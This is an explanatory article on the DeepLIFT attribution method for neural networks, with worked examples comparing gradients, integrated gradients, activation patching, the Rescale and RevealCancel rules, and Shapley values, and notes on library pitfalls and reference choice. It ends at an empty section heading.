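# DeepLIFT and tracing a neural network's output to its neurons: method, cost and limits

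## What does it mean to trace an output back to neurons?

DeepLIFT (short for Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is a method for explaining one output of a neural network. A user picks the output, such as the score that an image classifier gives to the label "8", and a reference input, such as an all-black image. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values on the actual image with those on the reference. It then divides the difference in the output among the pixels, or among the units inside the network, by giving each one a numerical score. Dividing up an output this way is called attribution.

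Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) at Stanford University described a first version of DeepLIFT in a preprint, *Not Just A Black Box*, and tried it on small photographs and DNA sequences. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) added a new rule for assigning scores in a revised version, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Genomics was a main application from the start. The human genome contains millions of stretches of DNA, each a few hundred letters long, where proteins bind to short "words" such as GATAA and so regulate genes. A network can learn to recognise these stretches from examples, but a biologist also wants to know which letters produced the prediction, which is an attribution problem.

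DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass through the network for each output it explains. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists poor scaling among the main limits of explaining large models by their internal parts. These claims are compatible because "tracing" covers several tasks that require different amounts of computation.

### Neurons, activations and gradients

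A neural network is a long calculation made of small units. Each unit, or neuron, takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The number y is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the input varies. The function f must be nonlinear, since a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the activation is 3. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, so the activation is 0 and the neuron is inactive.

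The forward pass computes every layer in order, from the input to the output. The backward pass runs the other way and usually computes gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the output changes when that neuron's activation changes by a tiny amount. By the chain rule, we can find this rate by multiplying the rates along each path from the neuron to the output, then adding up the products. Each layer can reuse the results from the layer after it, so a single backward pass gives the gradient of one output with respect to every neuron and every input without listing the paths. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, while attribution keeps the weights fixed and examines the inputs and activations.

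A ReLU passes a gradient back unchanged when it is active and multiplies it by zero when it is inactive.

### Inputs, neurons and connections

Tracing an output can mean finding the inputs that mattered, such as pixels, words or DNA letters. This is called input attribution, and most early methods were used for it. It can show that the pixels around an animal's ears drove the label "cat", but as Barez and colleagues point out, it does not show how the network represents those pixels or processes them from layer to layer.

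A different aim is to find the internal neurons that mattered. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) treats this as a separate problem and shows why picking the neurons with the largest activations is a bad way to solve it. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but it can lower the network's output if the weights after it are negative. A large activation therefore doesn't show whether the neuron raised or lowered the output, and if the later weights are close to zero, the neuron may have had hardly any effect.

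Even a correct list of important neurons doesn't show which neurons acted through which others. Suppose that neurons A and B both affect an output C. A might drive B, which then drives C, or A might drive C directly while B takes input from A and boosts or cancels A's signal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that these two arrangements look the same when whole components are tested one at a time. Telling them apart requires scoring the connections, called edges. A circuit is a small set of neurons and edges that together produce some behaviour.

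DeepLIFT's backward pass produces scores for both inputs and hidden neurons. Working out the edges between them requires more than one score per neuron.

### Changing a part and running the network again

The most direct way to learn whether an input or neuron matters is to change it, rerun the network and see what happens to the output. This is called perturbation. Researchers have perturbed inputs by covering patches of an image or introducing virtual mutations into a DNA sequence one position at a time. For neurons, they usually use ablation, which sets an activation to a fixed value and recomputes everything downstream.

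Zero is the simplest fixed value, but it has no special meaning for most neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the neuron's average over a dataset slightly more principled. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) reset each neuron to its activation on the reference input, which matches the comparison DeepLIFT makes.

Activation patching is a more selective version that takes the replacement value from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". One runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and checks how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved. Repeating this for each part of the model shows where it handles the landmark.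 The two sentences share their language and grammar, so parts that deal only with those do not show up. Replacing the Louvre sentence with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead locate the parts that respond to the language.

Patching also works on a single connection, or edge. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that patching a whole component changes what every later component receives from it, whereas patching an edge changes what only one later component receives. Patching edges would therefore distinguish the two arrangements of A, B and C.

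An advantage of perturbation is that it directly measures how the output changes when part of the network is changed. The result still depends on what researchers change and how they measure the effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the method of corrupting the input and the metric for the output, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. Perturbation also takes a lot of computation, since every change needs its own forward pass.

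### Passing a score back from the output

Backward methods avoid the reruns. They start with the output and pass a score back through the layers until every neuron and input has a share. The gradient itself is the simplest such score, but it only measures sensitivity. A weight of 3 on an input that happens to be 0 contributes nothing to the sum, and the gradient is 3 all the same. Multiplying by the input repairs this. For a network that computes F from inputs x₁, x₂, …, gradient times input gives

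score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

If F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the inputs are 2 and 5, multiplying each input by its gradient gives scores of 6 and 10. Each score is exactly how much F would decrease if that input were set to zero. For a nonlinear network, Shrikumar and colleagues described this product in 2016 as a first-order approximation of that decrease. This approximation assumes that the gradient stays constant as the input goes to zero. The same formula works for a hidden neuron, with its activation in place of the input.

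Integrated gradients drops the assumption of a constant slope. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a reference input x′, which they call the baseline, and move in a straight line to the actual input x. They average the gradient along the way and multiply it by the distance travelled:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

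Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. The scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and DeepLIFT has the same property under the name summation-to-delta. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, which they say takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

### Where gradients fail

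A network with two inputs and one ReLU is enough to break both the gradient and the simplest kind of perturbation. Shrikumar and colleagues used it in 2017 to motivate DeepLIFT:

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

| i₁ | i₂ | 1 − i₁ − i₂ | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose both inputs are 1, so that y = 1. The ReLU is inactive, so the gradient of y with respect to each input is zero, and so is gradient times input. Ablating either input alone, by setting it to 0, leaves y at 1. Both tests therefore give each input a score of zero, even though setting both inputs to 0 takes y from 1 to 0, so together they account for the whole output. This is called the saturation problem. The inputs' effect on y has already reached its limit, so a small change to them, or the removal of just one, doesn't change y.

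The hidden neuron h has the same problem. Its activation is 0, so its gradient times activation is also 0, and setting it to 0 changes nothing. Setting h to 1, its activation when both inputs are off, lowers y to 0. Setting it to 0.25, its average over the four rows of the table, lowers y to 0.75. Three reasonable ways of ablating one neuron thus give three different answers. The neuron matters because it is inactive here but active on the reference, and DeepLIFT builds this comparison into its scores.

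Integrated gradients also handles this case. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ReLU is active for the first half, and the gradient of y with respect to each input is 1. The ReLU is inactive for the second half, so the gradient is 0. Each input gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change in y.

Saturation and redundancy are separate difficulties, though they coincide in this network. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-input example of saturation, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a reference of 0 and an actual input of 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, so the gradient at 2 is zero. Perturbation still works here, because setting x to 0 reduces the output to 0. Changing one input at a time fails when a second input can produce the same output, an arrangement Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate. Removing either part alone leaves the output unchanged,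 but starting with both off and restoring one reveals its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda also report that language models contain backup components that take over when another component fails. In one measurement these compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the redundancy in real models is considerable but seems to be partial.

The second standard failure is the thresholding problem, which Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate with a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so that y = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and gradient times input are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the gradient is now 1, so gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. These scores correctly sum to the output, but the split is absurd because a negligible change in the input has raised the score of x from 0 to 10.01. At the same input, integrated gradients with a reference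 of 0 gives x a score of 0.01, because the gradient is 0 between 0 and 10 and 1 only between 10 and 10.01.

How often these failures matter depends on the network and the data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and inferred that saturation and thresholding are not common there. On simulated DNA, they did see the threshold effect. Scores from gradient times input jumped once a match to a binding pattern reached a certain strength, then barely differed between good matches and better ones.

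### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, and they contain more than weighted sums and ReLUs. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its results:

new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

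Attention moves information between token positions by taking a weighted average of vectors computed from other positions, with weights that depend on the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size. "Neuron" can refer to any single number in a network, but in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), as in much of the work on language models, it means one of these hidden units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes of a circuit. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities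 for the next token.

Between these steps the model normalises its vectors, rescaling them to keep the numbers in a manageable range. The Llama 3 models, for instance, divide each number by the root mean square of the whole vector, so every number affects every other. Attention multiplies activations by weights computed from the input, and the MLPs in these models multiply pairs of activations. None of these operations is a weighted sum or a function of a single number, the only two operations in the small networks above.

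## How does DeepLIFT give each neuron a contribution?

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT for networks made of weighted sums and functions of a single number. It has a rule for each kind of operation, which divides a change in the result among the numbers that went into it. A backward pass combines these local rules into scores for the whole network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the reference input and save every neuron's activation.
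2. Run the network on the actual input and save the activations again.
3. Subtract the first set from the second. This gives each neuron's difference-from-reference, marked Δ. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the actual input and 2 on the reference, its Δ is 3.
4. Choose a target, usually an output of the network, and work back from it layer by layer, computing a number called a multiplier for each neuron. The multiplier times the neuron's Δ is its contribution to the target.

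Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining models built in the PyTorch framework, runs the two forward passes together by stacking the input and the reference into one batch. A different reference can give very different scores. All the examples below use a reference of zeros.

The backward pass must compute the multipliers of hidden neurons on its way to the inputs, so scoring those neurons needs no extra procedure. The inventors' software, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, can return the scores of several layers in one call. For some vision tasks, the lab recommends using a later layer's scores instead of the pixel scores.

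### Multipliers and their chain rule

Let C(x, t) stand for the contribution of neuron x to the target t. DeepLIFT requires that

C(x₁, t) + C(x₂, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt

where x₁ to xₙ are a set of neurons that together determine t, with none to spare. In a simple network, any full layer is such a set. This requirement is summation-to-delta, and it applies to each layer separately. If the last hidden layer accounts for all of Δt, so does the layer before it, and adding up the scores of both layers would count the same change twice.

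The multiplier is the contribution per unit of difference:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

DeepLIFT's multiplier resembles a gradient, but it covers the whole distance from the reference to the actual value instead of a tiny change. For a function of one number, the gradient is the slope of the curve at a single point, while the multiplier is the slope of the straight line between the points on the curve at the reference and actual values.

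Now suppose that inputs xᵢ feed hidden neurons yⱼ, which in turn feed a target z. Given the multipliers for each of these two stages, DeepLIFT gets the multiplier from an input all the way to the target by the chain rule for multipliers:

m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) × m(yⱼ, z)

DeepLIFT multiplies together the multipliers along each path from xᵢ to z, then adds up the products. Gradients follow a rule of the same form, so DeepLIFT can reuse backpropagation and needs only one backward pass.

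The chain rule for multipliers follows from an idea that Shrikumar and colleagues set out in 2016. If x accounts for a third of the change in y, then x is credited with a third of y's contribution to the target. Adding these shares over all the neurons that x feeds gives x's contribution, and dividing that by Δx gives the chain rule. Using multipliers also avoids computing the shares directly, which would require dividing by Δy, a value that may be close to zero.

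The chain rule preserves the sum. To see this, add up the contributions of all the inputs to z:

Σᵢ C(xᵢ, z) = Σᵢ Δxᵢ × Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) × m(yⱼ, z)

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) × Σᵢ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) × Δxᵢ

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) × Δyⱼ

= Δz

The second line only changes the order of addition. The third line holds because the inputs' contributions to each yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ, and the last line holds because the hidden neurons' contributions add up to Δz. The same argument extends the result to any number of layers.

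This guarantees that the contributions add up to the total change in output, but not that the change is divided sensibly among the inputs. A rule that always assigned the entire change to one arbitrarily chosen input would also give the correct total. Whether the scores are meaningful therefore depends on the local rules.

### The Linear rule and the Rescale rule

The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, then subtracting the reference value of y from its actual value gives

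Δy = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + …

Each input's contribution is its own term, wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is its weight. Koenen and Wright (2023) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that the bias b is the same on both runs and cancels out of the difference. DeepLIFT therefore never gives any of the score to a bias.

The Rescale rule covers functions of a single number, such as the ReLU. If y = f(x), then x is the only possible source of the change in y, so its contribution is all of Δy and its multiplier is

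m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

In the threshold example y = ReLU(x − 10), with a reference of 0, an input of x = 10.01 gives Δy = 0.01 and Δx = 10.01. The multiplier is therefore about 0.001, and the contribution of x is 0.01. The contribution grows smoothly from 0 at the threshold, whereas gradient times input jumps there.

The ratio is undefined when Δx is zero and numerically unstable when Δx is very close to zero. In these cases Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient of f, which the ratio approaches as Δx shrinks. PyHealth, a Python library for machine learning on medical data, switches to the gradient when the difference is at most one ten-millionth.

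A weighted sum that hardly changes has a contribution close to zero, but its multiplier still matters because its inputs may have changed a lot. Let h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1), with both inputs at 5 and a reference of zeros. The sum inside the ReLU is 1 on both runs, so the ratio of the ReLU's output change to its input change is 0/0. Using the gradient, which is 1 there, as the multiplier gives x₁ a contribution of 5 and x₂ a contribution of −5. A multiplier of zero would give both inputs a contribution of zero. Either choice satisfies summation-to-delta, but only the gradient shows that two large effects have cancelled.

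Together, the two rules solve the saturated network, h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) and y = 1 − h, with both inputs at 1:

| | Reference (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

DeepLIFT works back from y. The multiplier of h is its weight, −1. The multiplier from the sum to h is −1 / −2 = 0.5, and the multiplier from each input to the sum is −1. Multiplying along the path from each input to y gives (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Both inputs have a Δ of 1, so each gets a contribution of 0.5, and the two add up to the change in y. The hidden neuron h gets the whole change, (−1) × (−1) = 1, even though it is inactive.

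### A network with two hidden neurons

A slightly larger network shows how contributions from different paths combine:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 3h₁ − h₂

The actual input is (2, 1). The two forward passes give these values:

| | Reference (0, 0) | Input (2, 1) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
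| h₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multipliers of the hidden neurons are their weights, 3 and −1. Their contributions are therefore 3 × 1 = 3 for h₁ and −1 × 2 = −2 for h₂, which add up to Δy = 1.

To reach the inputs, the backward pass crosses the two ReLUs. By the Rescale rule, the first has a multiplier of 1/1 = 1 and the second has a multiplier of 2/3, since the sum inside it rose by 3 but h₂ rose by only 2. The first unit of the rise went into getting over the threshold. For the inputs, this gives

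m(x₁, y) = 3 × 1 × 1 + (−1) × 2/3 × 1 = 7/3

m(x₂, y) = 3 × 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 2/3 × 1 = −11/3

Multiplying by the differences of 2 and 1 gives contributions of about 4.67 and −3.67, which again add up to 1. The calculation can also keep the paths apart:

| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | −1.33 | 4.67 |
| x₂ | −3 | −0.67 | −3.67 |
| Total | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The bottom row shows the hidden neurons' contributions, and the right-hand column shows the inputs' contributions. An ordinary backward pass sums over the paths and returns only these totals. The four numbers inside the table show how much each input contributed through each neuron, and computing them requires the extra step of tracking the paths separately.

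Kundaje Lab explains that a negative score means the input pushed the output below its reference value, and that unimportant inputs have scores near zero. Here x₂ has a large negative score because it lowers h₁, which has a weight of 3, and raises h₂, which has a negative weight.

Gradient times input gives different scores. Both ReLUs are active, so the gradient of y is 3 − 1 = 2 for x₁ and −3 − 1 = −4 for x₂. Multiplying by the inputs gives scores of 4 and −4, which add up to 0, although y is 1. The missing 1 comes from the bias of −1 in h₂, which has a gradient of −1 and so a score of 1. DeepLIFT gives the bias no score and spreads this 1 over the inputs.

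The two methods can agree when a network has no biases. If the network uses only ReLUs and the reference is all zeros, every reference activation is zero. Each multiplier is then ReLU(z)/z, which, like the gradient, is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Koenen and Wright give a looser condition for this agreement, which requires a reference of zeros and functions that pass through the origin. The network above meets that condition, but the two methods still give it different scores because it has a bias.

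Integrated gradients also gives 4.67 and −3.67. The two methods always agree in a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, the sum inside each ReLU changes at a constant rate, so the ReLU's average gradient equals its change in output divided by its change in input. In deeper networks, the sums in later layers no longer change at a constant rate, so the two methods can give different contributions.

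### Where Rescale gives a misleading answer

Shrikumar and colleagues show the weakness of the Rescale rule on a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

At (3, 2), the ReLU outputs 1 and the result is 3 − 1 = 2. The ReLU is active and its reference activation is 0, so its multiplier is 1. i₁ affects the output directly, with a multiplier of 1, and through the ReLU, with a multiplier of −1. These multipliers cancel, so i₁ gets a contribution of 0 and i₂ gets the entire 2.

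The scores give all the credit to i₂, although the output needed both inputs. If i₁ had stayed at its reference value of 0, the result would have been 0 whatever the value of i₂. Gradient times input and integrated gradients have the same defect. There is a case for giving i₁ no credit, since a small change in it wouldn't affect the result.

Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory, offer a way of sharing credit for a joint result. Imagine that players join a game one at a time, and that each gets credit for the change in the result when they join. The credit depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value of a player is the average of their credit over all possible orders:

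φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(i and the players before i) − v(the players before i)]

Here n is the number of players, v is the result a group achieves, and the sum runs over all n! orders. In a network, the players are the inputs, and an input joins by changing from its reference value to its actual value. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) also uses this reading, with the average of a dataset as the reference.

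For min(i₁, i₂) at (3, 2), there are two orders. If i₁ comes first, the output stays at 0, since min(0, 0) and min(3, 0) are both 0, so i₁ gets no credit and i₂ gets 2. If i₂ comes first, i₂ gets no credit and i₁ gets 2. The average is 1 for each input.

The Shapley values always add up to the total change, and inputs with interchangeable roles get equal shares. Their drawback is the amount of computation they need, since the number of orders grows very fast with the number of inputs.

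### The RevealCancel rule

RevealCancel applies Shapley values to two players at each neuron. One player is all the terms that push the neuron's weighted sum up from its reference value, and the other is all the terms that push it down. With two players, there are only two orders of adding them to average over.

Let x be the sum that enters the function f, with reference value x⁰, and let Δx⁺ and Δx⁻ be the total upward and downward pushes. RevealCancel splits the change in y = f(x) into two parts:

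Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

In the first line, the first bracket is the effect of the upward push alone, and the second is its effect once the downward push is there. The second line does the same for the downward push. Adding the two lines cancels the middle terms and leaves f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰), which is Δy, so summation-to-delta still holds.

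The positive and negative parts of a neuron's difference from its reference each get their own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻. The backward pass carries both multipliers for each neuron, and the neuron's contribution is the sum of its two parts, each times its own multiplier. Under the Linear and Rescale rules the two multipliers are equal, so the backward pass needs only one.

The Linear rule needs an addition for hidden neurons whose positive and negative parts cancel exactly, leaving a Δ of zero. It would be unclear whether such a neuron pushed the next sum up or down. Shrikumar and colleagues assign half of its weight to each direction, so that both parts still pass their scores back.

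In the network for min(i₁, i₂), the sum inside the ReLU is i₁ − i₂, with an upward push of 3 and a downward push of −2. Substituting these values gives

Δh⁺ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 2

Δh⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 3) = −1

The ReLU has a weight of −1 in the output. The input i₁ contributes −2 through the ReLU and 3 through its direct connection, for a total of 1. The input i₂ contributes −(−1) = 1 through the ReLU. Both contributions match the exact Shapley values.

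For the network with two hidden neurons, RevealCancel comes close to the Shapley values without matching them:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Resetting one input to 0 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 4.67 | −3.67 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 3.17 | −2.17 | 1 |
| Exact Shapley values | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The inputs push h₁ in opposite directions, so RevealCancel treats them as separate players and divides the change in h₁ exactly as Shapley values would. Both inputs push h₂ upwards, so RevealCancel treats them as a single player and divides their joint credit of 2 in proportion to their pushes, giving 1.33 to x₁ and 0.67 to x₂. The exact Shapley shares are 1.5 and 0.5, because x₁ can take h₂ over its threshold alone and x₂ can't. The hidden neurons contribute 3 and −2 under either rule, since y is a weighted sum of them.

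The table also shows that an input's contribution can differ from how much the output changes when that input is removed. Under Rescale, x₁ has a contribution of 4.67, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers y only from 1 to 0. Removing x₁ also removes what x₂ was counteracting, and a single score for x₁ can't express that interaction.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) places both rules in a larger family that splits a neuron's inputs into K groups. Each group gets its exact Shapley value, which is then divided proportionally among the inputs in that group. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would come closer to the exact values at each neuron, but the number of evaluations of f grows exponentially with K, from two for Rescale to four for RevealCancel. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) traces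 the difference between the two rules to how they handle the interaction between upward and downward pushes. Rescale divides this interaction without regard to direction, while RevealCancel treats the two sides separately.

Even a perfect split at every neuron would not guarantee exact Shapley values for a deep network. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes how RevealCancel computes exact values for the two groups and then passes them back linearly. This linear step assumes that each unit of a neuron's activation has the same effect on later layers, which is not true when a later neuron has its own threshold.

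### When to prefer Rescale

RevealCancel can also assign importance where there is none. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale for neurons whose small fluctuations below a threshold are only noise.

Suppose a neuron detects a pattern in DNA, with h = ReLU(z − 3) and a reference value of 0 for z. On some stretch of DNA, a few letters match the pattern and push z up by 4, while others don't match and push it down by 2. This brings z to 2, below the threshold of 3, so h stays at 0. Under Rescale, Δh is 0, so the multiplier is 0 and no letter gets any score through this neuron. RevealCancel takes into account that the upward push alone would have raised h to 1. It averages each push's effect over the two orders in which the pushes can be added, which gives the matching letters a total of 0.5 and the others −0.5. These scores still sum to 0, but letters now have nonzero scores for a pattern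 that the neuron didn't detect.

A negative contribution can be informative or noise, depending on what the neuron does in the network. A biologist may want to see it if it comes from a repressor that really did block a signal, but it is noise if it comes from random letters.

The Kundaje Lab software therefore lets users choose a rule for each layer. Neurons in a convolutional layer apply the same small set of weights at every position, which suits them to detecting local patterns. Each neuron in a dense layer receives input from the whole layer before it. For genomics, the software by default applies Rescale to convolutional layers, where weak partial matches are common, and RevealCancel to dense layers, where the network combines the detected patterns. For the MNIST digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used RevealCancel throughout.

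### Taking the maximum of several neurons

Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each small group. Max-pooling has several inputs but isn't a weighted sum, so neither the Linear nor the Rescale rule applies. In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues assigned the whole change in the pooled output to the neuron with the largest activation on the actual input.

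That works when every neuron in the group has the same reference activation, but it can fail when the reference activations differ. Suppose neuron a falls from 3 on the reference to 1 on the actual input, while neuron b rises from 0 to 2. The maximum falls from 3 to 2. Neuron b now has the largest activation, so the 2016 rule gives it a contribution of −1, even though b rose and the maximum fell because of a.

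DeepSHAP, a later method that averages DeepLIFT scores over several references, handles this better. It assigns a rise in the maximum to the neuron that is largest on the actual input, and a fall to the neuron that was largest on the reference, so in this example a gets −1 and b gets 0. Captum's code does the same. Kundaje Lab says the problem has rarely mattered in its work, but in 2017 the inventors still listed how to treat maximum operations as an open question. Multiplying two activations, as gates and attention layers do, needs another rule.

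### What can go wrong in software

Most libraries implement DeepLIFT by modifying an existing backward pass. A framework such as PyTorch already multiplies gradients from layer to layer, so a library only has to replace the gradient of each nonlinear function with Δy/Δx to get DeepLIFT multipliers. RevealCancel doesn't fit this scheme easily, according to Kundaje Lab, and the DeepSHAP and DeepExplain packages leave it out. Captum's DeepLIFT documentation lists only Rescale as supported. Someone who runs DeepLIFT today may well be using Rescale, which gives the inputs of min(3, 2) contributions of 0 and 2.

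The scores also depend on how the programmer wrote the network. For a direct call to PyTorch's minimum function, Captum uses a special rule that averages over the two orders and gives each input a score of 1. If the network builds the same minimum from a subtraction and a ReLU, Captum applies Rescale and the scores are 0 and 2. Both programs compute the same output for every input, so the scores differ only because of how the function was written.

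Another danger is that the library may not recognise a nonlinear operation. As tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* explains, implementations usually keep a list of nonlinear operations to override, and the scores are incorrect if the network uses one that isn't listed. If the ReLU in the saturated network were missing, for instance, its ordinary gradient of 0 would give both inputs a score of 0. Summation-to-delta would reveal the mistake, because the scores would add up to 0 even though y changed by 1.

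Contributions can also add up to the correct total and still be wrong. PyHealth multiplies the ordinary gradient of each ReLU by a correction factor that should turn it into the Rescale multiplier. But when a ReLU is inactive on the actual input, its gradient is 0, so the product is 0 whatever the factor. As written, the code gives both inputs of the saturated network a score of 0, which is the failure DeepLIFT was meant to fix. PyHealth then rescales all the scores so that they add up to the change in the output. Suppose the saturated network had a third input, so that y = 1 − h + i₃. With all three inputs at 1 and a reference of zeros, the correct contributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The code would compute 0, 0 and 1, then double them to 0, 0 and 2 to match the total change of 2.

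### Choosing the target: before the sigmoid or softmax

A classifier usually ends with a function that turns its scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, this is often the sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. For several classes it is the softmax:

pᵢ = e^yᵢ / (e^y₁ + e^y₂ + … + e^yₙ)

The numbers that enter these functions are the logits. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend tracing a logit instead of the final probability.

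The DeepLIFT paper recommends tracing the logit instead of the probability because probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits the contributions. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ and the output is σ(y). If the reference inputs are both 0, the reference output is 0.5. When x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, the output rises to almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets the whole increase of about 0.5. When both inputs are 100, the output is still almost exactly 1, so each input gets only about 0.25. The score of x₁ has halved, although its effect on the logit is the same. Tracing the logit gives x₁ a contribution of 100 in both cases, so its scores are comparable across examples.

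Measuring contributions to the logit also has a drawback. Once the logit is at 100, adding another 100 makes practically no difference to the probability, but the contributions still count it as evidence for the answer.

The softmax brings a further complication, because each probability depends on all the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A neuron that adds 5 to each of three logits therefore has no effect on the prediction, but DeepLIFT would give it a contribution of 5 to every class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the neuron's mean contribution over all n classes:

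C′(x, yᵢ) = C(x, yᵢ) − (1/n) × Σⱼ C(x, yⱼ)

The neuron that contributes 5, 5 and 5 now gets 0, 0 and 0. A neuron that contributes 6, 3 and 0 gets 3, 0 and −3, which means it contributes more to the first class than to the third.

Computing the mean in this formula directly takes one backward pass per class. Kundaje Lab recommends a shortcut from the 2016 paper. Each neuron that feeds the logits has one weight per class, and the shortcut subtracts the mean of those weights from each of them. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one backward pass from the chosen logit then gives the corrected scores. These scores add up to the change in that logit minus the change in the average logit.

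## What should the reference input be?

DeepLIFT's scores explain why a network's output on one input differs from its output on the reference. Choosing the reference therefore means choosing the question. A weighted sum is enough to show the effect. Let y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, with an actual input of (4, 1), so that y = 11. By the Linear rule, each contribution is the weight times the input's difference from the reference:

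| Reference | y on the reference | Δy | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| (6, 0) | 12 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| (4, 3) | 17 | −6 | 0 | −6 |

The network and the actual input are the same in every row, but x₁ has a positive score in the first, a negative score in the second and no score in the third. All three results are correct because each row compares the input with a different reference.

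Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to use their knowledge of the subject and ask what they want to measure differences against. The Kundaje Lab suggests that the reference should keep the properties the user doesn't care about and scramble the ones that matter. It also recommends checking the network's output on the reference. If a blank image gets a high score for "8", the contributions will only explain how the actual image changes that score.

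### What zero leaves out

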